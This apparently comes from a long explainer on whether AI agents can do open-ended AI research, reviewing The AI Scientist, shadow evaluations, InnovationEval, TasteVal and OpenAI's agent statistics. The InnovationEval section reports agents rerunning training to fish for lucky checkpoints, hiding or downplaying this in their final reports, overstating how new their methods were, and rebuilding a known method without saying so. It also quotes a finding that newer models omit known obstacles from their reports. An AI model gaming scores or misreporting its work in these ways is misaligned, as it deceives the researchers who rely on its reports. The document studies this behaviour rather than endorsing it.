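The searches described so far all used an evaluator, or at least a model acting as a judge, to choose which candidates to build on. For much research, nobody can write an evaluator in advance. A researcher has to decide what evidence would settle a question, whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was flawed, and when a result is good enough to publish. Several recent studies test whether agents can make these decisions themselves.

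Of the main systems tested, only The AI Scientist uses evolutionary search, and only for part of its work. The rest are general-purpose agents with no rule for selecting parents from an archive. Their failures are therefore evidence about the research judgement of language models, not about evolutionary search itself. These failures are still relevant to evolutionary search, because a search without a mechanical score has to rely on that judgement.

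### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and university researchers, takes a field from the user and produces a complete paper on a topic within it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's work into four phases.

1. Ideas. The system builds up an archive of research ideas, each with a rationale and a plan for experiments. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
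2. Experiments. It writes and runs the code, plots the results and keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal.
3. Writing. It fills in a blank conference template section by section and spends 20 rounds looking for papers to cite.
4. Review. A language-model reviewer scores the finished paper.

In the template-based mode, people supply working code and the system carries out the steps of its plan in order. In the template-free mode, the system writes the starting program itself and improves it by tree search. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the planned experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which matter. The best program from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. This counts as evolutionary search, though the selection is among experiments within one project, not among finished papers.

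The system's own automated reviewer rated papers higher as the search ran more experiments and as newer language models became available. The significance of this result depends on the reviewer's accuracy, which was 66 percent on conference papers from 2025, giving equal weight to accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment also scored 66 percent, but the automated reviewer accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the human reviewers.

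That difference matters if most generated papers are weak. Suppose 5 papers in 100 deserve acceptance. At those error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 4 of the good papers and 49 of the bad ones, so only 1 in 13 accepted papers would be good. A search that used this reviewer as its evaluator could raise the score in many ways without improving the research.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers generated by an AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

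The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would average about two acceptances, and would get one or none about one time in five. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly disappointing, though three papers are too few to show whether they were worse than typical submissions. The workshop also invited negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

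People selected the most promising outputs at every stage. They chose the final three papers by checking that each idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and the formatting was right, but they did not edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues rightly argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost, but someone would still have had to find those three. Of the four decisions that people usually keep, the system took over much of the search procedure and part of choosing the problem, while people still decided which results to believe.

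### Two shadow evaluations

Peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS, a major conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many generated papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, called shadow evaluation. An agent is given the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings online or remember them from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

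The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The goal of the other was a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN. The detector would warn when new data differ too much from the data the model was given before.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model calls, and separate GPU credit. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents, and get AI reviews of its drafts. The original authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

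| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite at the end. Before seeing the results, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so the agents did better on this than expected.

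The logs show that the problems came from the agents' decisions. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploring different methods but settled on one after 5. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then kept to the same direction although more than 100 hours remained. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedruns had made a similar mistake by dropping whole families of ideas after one seed.

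The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. As they rejected each idea, they moved on to a less interesting one. The TabPFN agent finally argued that no detector of the kind it was testing could work, although it had shown only that a few versions had failed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Better feedback would probably not have been enough. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

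Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train agents to do better research. But both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI Scientist's reviewer seems to accept too many papers. Neither experiment shows that an AI reviewer could replace an evaluator in a long search.

The agents also managed their resources badly. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

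To check whether the scaffold had caused the poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a dataset that had changed naturally rather than artificially, but it made no new contribution either.

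Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some core team members are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclosed this and included collaborators with other views, who disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were too committed to early conclusions.

The test is also limited because no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original researchers had months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that neither of the main runs used its full budget and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This reply convincingly defends the claim that the agents failed, but it doesn't show how much worse they did than a person would have in the same time.

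An archive of research directions might have prevented one of the failures, since the agents could have returned to an ambitious idea after a weak first test. A search with an archive would still need a way to tell which ideas were worth retrying. Running such a search on the same two questions would test whether the archive helps.

### InnovationEval's hidden method

In InnovationEval, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, the agents had a score to raise but had to do it with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of the first version, in which the agents had to beat a strong existing baseline by inventing a technique for the later stage of a language model's training. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models in the main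 test had not seen the recent paper that introduced SDPO.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, almost twice as much as Prime Intellect's longest speedrun, and had no internet access. If $S$ is the score reached with each method, the share of the human gain that an agent achieved is

$$\frac{S_{\text{agent}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{SDPO}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Sol reached 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of its gain was not permitted by the task's rules. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part, the share fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable's technique gave no improvement.

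Both agents' reports were misleading. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which raised their best scores by luck. Their records show they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Both agents also presented their methods as newer than they were.

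The shadow evaluations found no significant reward hacking of this kind. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. One possible reason is that they could submit a negative result, while the task in InnovationEval was to produce an improvement. In both tests, though, people had to check the work closely to judge its value.

Newer models may not fix the reporting problem by themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles from reports on their work.

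Owen and Bye also tested whether coming up with the idea was the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several poor results. In another experiment, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result, so they also had trouble carrying out the idea.

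InnovationEval compares these agents with SDPO, a single successful method. Failed human projects rarely become papers, so a research team given the same assignment might also fall short of SDPO. The agents' failure to match it therefore doesn't show that they are worse than a typical research team.

### Designing experiments and judging ideas

A newer test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), has a more favourable result. The model being tested plans experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same for every model, writes the code. Each of the eight tasks has a fixed research problem and a budget of 40 hours on an H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

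A model's multiplier is the computation an expert uses to reach a score divided by the computation the model needs to match it. If the expert takes 20 GPU-hours and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its cost per run was about one-thirtieth of the experts' average.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but progress measured by final score has not sped up and has a doubling time of 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because a small improvement in the score may take a lot of computation late in a task, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's score much sooner without achieving a much higher final score.

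This is good evidence that the best models can plan a series of experiments when someone supplies the problem and the score. Sherburn also counts choosing interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test that.

Two other tests do examine how models judge ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong and fairly consistent preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the sampling error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was only modestly better than chance.

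Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in total. They then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. This fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But *IdeaTaste* measures similarity to human research, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would get a low score.

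### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Most agents in AI companies work under human direction, and the question is how much help they need. In November 2026, OpenAI reported on the agents its researchers use. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

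The success rate depends heavily on the type of task. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report on ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
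| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for coding are low, although engineering was the agents' strength in the shadow evaluations. This may be because code for running a company's models has to work with large existing systems, while a research agent can write a small program of its own. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

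People still make most of the larger decisions. In OpenAI's earlier figures, agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in those figures.

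For the November report, OpenAI also asked staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Researchers who worked on safety or the later stages of training credited all the ideas to people, though models had helped carry them out. Some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

OpenAI, which sells the agents, made these measurements itself. The rise may partly reflect changes in the tasks researchers give the agents. The figures exaggerate the models' improvement if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, and understate it if researchers now delegate harder tasks. Independent researchers could control for this by giving old and new models the same tasks.

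### Why agents can set records and still fail these tests

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 35 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent. If an evaluator can recognize a success, ten attempts produce at least one with probability

$$1-0.65^{10}\approx 0.99.$$

Without a way to recognize a successful attempt, someone has to pick one of the ten at random, and the chance of success is still 35 percent. A project that needs three such steps, with no checks between them, succeeds only about 4 percent of the time. Real attempts share many of the same mistakes, so repetition helps less in practice than in this calculation. But the calculation shows how an unreliable agent can set records in a search with a good evaluator and fail on a project without one.

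A good evaluator also makes careful experiments easier. In Prime Intellect's runs, the agents could compare the loss after each change to the recipe with the previous loss. TasteVal also gives the agent a score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was a fair test of an idea, and they often decided too quickly.

InnovationEval fits this explanation less well, because its agents had a score and still did badly. Two differences from the speedrun may explain why. The speedrun agents could make large gains by combining known techniques, while the InnovationEval agents started from a strong baseline and had to find a new technique. Prime Intellect also required eight runs on fixed seeds for each record, which made a record less likely to come from a lucky rerun. METR notes more generally that agents may do well on "toy" benchmark problems without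 being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use.

Agents may still speed up AI research a great deal without passing these tests, because people can supply the missing judgement. The OpenAI staff surveyed said they would give up 40 percent of their team's members to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate question, they said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to do so.

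Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the shadow evaluation team, expect rapid progress on tasks with clear scores, such as making models more efficient. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they argue that these gains alone won't lead to explosive progress, because the parts of research that agents can't do will limit the overall pace.

By contrast, a METR investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. It saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version,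 so outsiders can't check whether human judgement is becoming a bottleneck.
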